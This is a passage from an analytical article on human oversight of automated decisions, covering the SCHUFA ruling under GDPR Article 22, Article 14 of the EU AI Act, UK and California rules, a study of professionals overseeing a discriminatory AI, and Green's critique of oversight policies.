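One organisation often produces a recommendation that another acts on. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit information company. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the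 decisions.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse refused to act against SCHUFA, and the woman went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't have the information. They asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

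The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes the condition as the score having a "determining role" in granting credit. The Court observed that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). It left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

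The ruling prevents a scoring company from avoiding Article 22 just because somebody else formally makes the final decision. But "in almost all cases" describes how often reviewers follow the score, which doesn't show whether they review carefully. If 50 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants should get a loan, a reviewer who judges every case correctly will still reject the other 950.

| Loan officer | Deserving applicants accepted (of 50) | Others accepted (of 950) | Share of low scores followed |
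|---|---|---|---|
| Examines every case | 40 | 5 | 95.5% |
| Overrides 20% at random | 10 | 190 | 80% |
| Approves every refusal | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first officer has a catch rate of 80% but follows the score almost as often as the officer who never looks. The random officer follows it least. A court that looked only at how often each officer followed the score might treat the random officer's decisions as the most human. But the judgment sets no percentage, and a court could also examine what the officers read and why they agreed with the score.

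### Article 14: what overseers must be able to do

The AI Act's duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the main provision on oversight. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them "effectively" during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

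The people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
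- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but awareness is a modest requirement. Telling Skitka's students to verify every directive made no difference to their errors.

Malfunctions are also hard to spot from individual cases, as the heart-sound experiment showed. A hospital that pooled its physicians' first judgements would be more likely to meet the requirement to detect "unexpected performance" than one that left detection to each physician.

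For most systems, Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. An organisation can comply by having someone monitor the system with the power to intervene, if this suits the risk. The resulting decisions could still count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, because a person who could have intervened but didn't has not necessarily taken part in them.

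The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter of the false matches get past both. If each catches 13.6%, as the testers in the coding-agent study did, about three-quarters get past both. Both reviewers may make the same mistake when two faces look alike, so the real protection could be weaker.

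Separate verification should at least stop the second reviewer from anchoring on the first, but it also increases wrong refusals. If each reviewer rejects 5% of correct matches, together they reject almost 10%. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

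A reviewer who understands the system, knows about automation bias and can press the stop button could satisfy every item on the list and still catch few errors. The best legal argument against accepting such a reviewer relies on the word "effectively" in the opening paragraph and the stated aim of preventing or minimising risks. No court has yet had to decide whether oversight that almost never prevents harm is effective, but one could conclude that it is not.

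### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

The AI Act's high-risk duties are not yet in force because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. *Artificial intelligence*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the new dates. Systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, must comply from 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

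The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), from May, explain which systems count as high-risk. They are not binding, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements. Arthur Cox, another law firm, points out that under the draft, adding a person to the process does not stop a system from being high-risk. Real human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act still has to meet all the other requirements, so it gains much less from hiring a nominal reviewer.

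Technical standards may matter more than the guidelines. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements, according to the Council of the EU's *Complying with AI Act requirements* (2025). The German standards body DIN published its edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which was open for public comment until 7 October 2026.

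DIN's contents list for the draft includes headings on reviewer overload, the time available to react, cases in which people can't intervene in real time, mechanisms to keep biometric reviewers independent, and testing for automation bias. The last of these is the most useful. A test could measure the catch rate by giving overseers wrong outputs and counting how many they reject, but it would measure very little if it only asked whether they had heard of automation bias.

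*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains why regulators can't rely on ordinary compliance tests for human oversight. An inspector can check whether a stop button works, but whether a person will press it at the right moment depends on training, workload and the cases they see. A checklist requires few resources, but regulators who use one may approve ineffective oversight. An experiment with real reviewers requires many more, and its result may not apply to another workplace.

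A single legal minimum for the catch rate would be inadequate, because a regulator would also need to consider the false override rate and set different thresholds for a missed tumour and a misdirected advertisement. It would be easier to require organisations to measure both rates and justify them in light of the harm at stake.

Until the standards are ready, companies have only provisional advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published practical recommendations and intends to update them as the standards develop. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly how companies should carry out oversight or how anyone will enforce it. The draft standard addresses how to carry out oversight, but not how it will be enforced.

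### The UK and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 largely replaced its version of Article 22. Organisations may now automate most kinds of significant decision if they provide safeguards, including human review for people who ask for it. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

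The UK's data protection regulator reported in March 2026 on its contacts with more than 30 employers. It concluded that most organisations did not realise they were making solely automated decisions without the required safeguards. They may have thought that having a recruiter somewhere in the process was enough.

California's privacy regulations, completed in 2025, give a more detailed definition. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 2027 to comply. The rules do not apply to a business whose reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

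| Legal text | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must do | What the reviewer must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Enough to be competent to change the decision | Consider all the relevant data | The decision |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | The system's abilities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | Monitor the system and interpret its output | Any output, and whether the system keeps running |
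| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Take a meaningful part in the decision | Not specified |
| California's regulations | How to interpret and use the output | Analyse the output and other relevant information | The decision |

California's test is the easiest to apply to reflexive approval, because someone who signs refusals in batches without opening the files has not analysed anything, whatever their authority. The UK's wording should exclude the same person but leaves more for the regulator and the courts to decide. None of the four texts clearly excludes someone who does the analysis and gets it wrong. The analysts in the farming study would probably count as meaningfully involved under all four, although the agent's preferences determined most of their choices.

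### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

Lawmakers often expect oversight to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they received money and chose how much to return. These people became the "applicants" for jobs and loans. The researchers used the applicants' results to train models that predicted who would do well.

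A "generic" AI used the applicants' gender and nationality among its inputs, while a "fair" AI did not. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. In the researchers' tests, it was about 91–92% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the fair AI, but they did not check either on a separate set of applicants.

The experiment involved 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with no AI (460 people), the fair AI (474) or the generic AI (477). The screen showed how much each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade, so participants could see when a woman lost points for her gender. The researchers also told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they hired solved more sums or the borrower they chose returned more money.

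Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which was discriminatory. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

They did not approve reflexively, because even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the grades' weak influence still turned a preference for women into a preference for men. An inspector who counted overrides would have found many and might have concluded that the oversight was working.

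The participants reduced the effect of the generic AI's discrimination by ignoring much of its advice, but they ignored the fair AI's advice about as often. Their catch rate was no higher than their false override rate, as with a reviewer who rejects advice at random. This comparison is approximate because the researchers did not label individual recommendations as right or wrong.

The European Commission (2025) concludes in its summary that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for reviewers who have no reason to put fairness first. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI, and nobody paid them to correct discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to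 override. Employers might get better results by giving such guidance and rewarding people for following it, but the experiment did not test this.

The participants' own prejudices also influenced the final choices, about as much with either AI as with none. An employer that buys a fair AI can't assume that decisions will be fair after human review. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the outcomes of the combined process, which would reveal discrimination whether it came from the AI or the reviewer.

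### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without dealing with their problems. An agency that would otherwise have to defend a dubious risk score can say that an official makes the final decision. If the score then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

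Green objects to both of the usual legal tests. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding someone with little influence. The apparently stronger test, "meaningful" involvement, usually requires that the reviewer can override the algorithm, understands it and avoids relying on it too much. But people often use the power to override badly, and explanations don't reliably help them recognise errors. Working conditions make this worse. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's later remark that overseers are "on a tight schedule", with many cases to review.

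Green proposes that an agency should have to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that empirical evidence supports the planned human oversight. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process. For a child-protection score, this could mean testing whether call screeners recognise wrong scores before the score influences any investigation. The Allegheny data suggest that the county could have made a reasonable case that screeners recognise scores that are too low, but a weaker case that they recognise scores that are too high.

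Collins and Green both start from evidence that people correct algorithms badly. Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks, while Green concludes that a government may have to do without the algorithm. These conclusions are compatible when an algorithm is accurate and its purpose is uncontroversial. They conflict when an accurate prediction is not a good enough reason for the decision, as with detaining someone for a crime they might commit.

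One reply, which the EDPS supports by setting out measures to help oversight protect people's rights, is that legislators should improve oversight rather than give up on it. Some reviewers do improve decisions, such as the tenth of bail judges who did better than the algorithm. Green's proposal would allow for them, since an agency could present that evidence. The two sides disagree about whether an agency may use the system before it has the evidence, and about who bears the consequences if the oversight fails.

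Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that, besides human oversight, it requires risk management, suitable data and adequate accuracy, and that Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after those measures. If regulators enforce these other requirements, this is a good answer to the charge that oversight excuses a faulty system. The same defence doesn't work for Article 22 of the GDPR, because one person's involvement can remove a decision from that article's protection altogether.

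Another defence of oversight duties is that they make someone answerable and give people a hearing, even if reviewers catch few errors. This defence fails when the official can't explain or change the decision.

Green's proposal also has drawbacks. A trial may not predict how reviewers will behave after a year of routine work, and an agency that waits for better evidence may keep using human decisions that are worse than the algorithm's. Public approval also suits a police force or welfare office better than a private lender. Regulators could demand evidence from companies without requiring public approval, through a test with known errors before launch and again once reviewers are used to the system.
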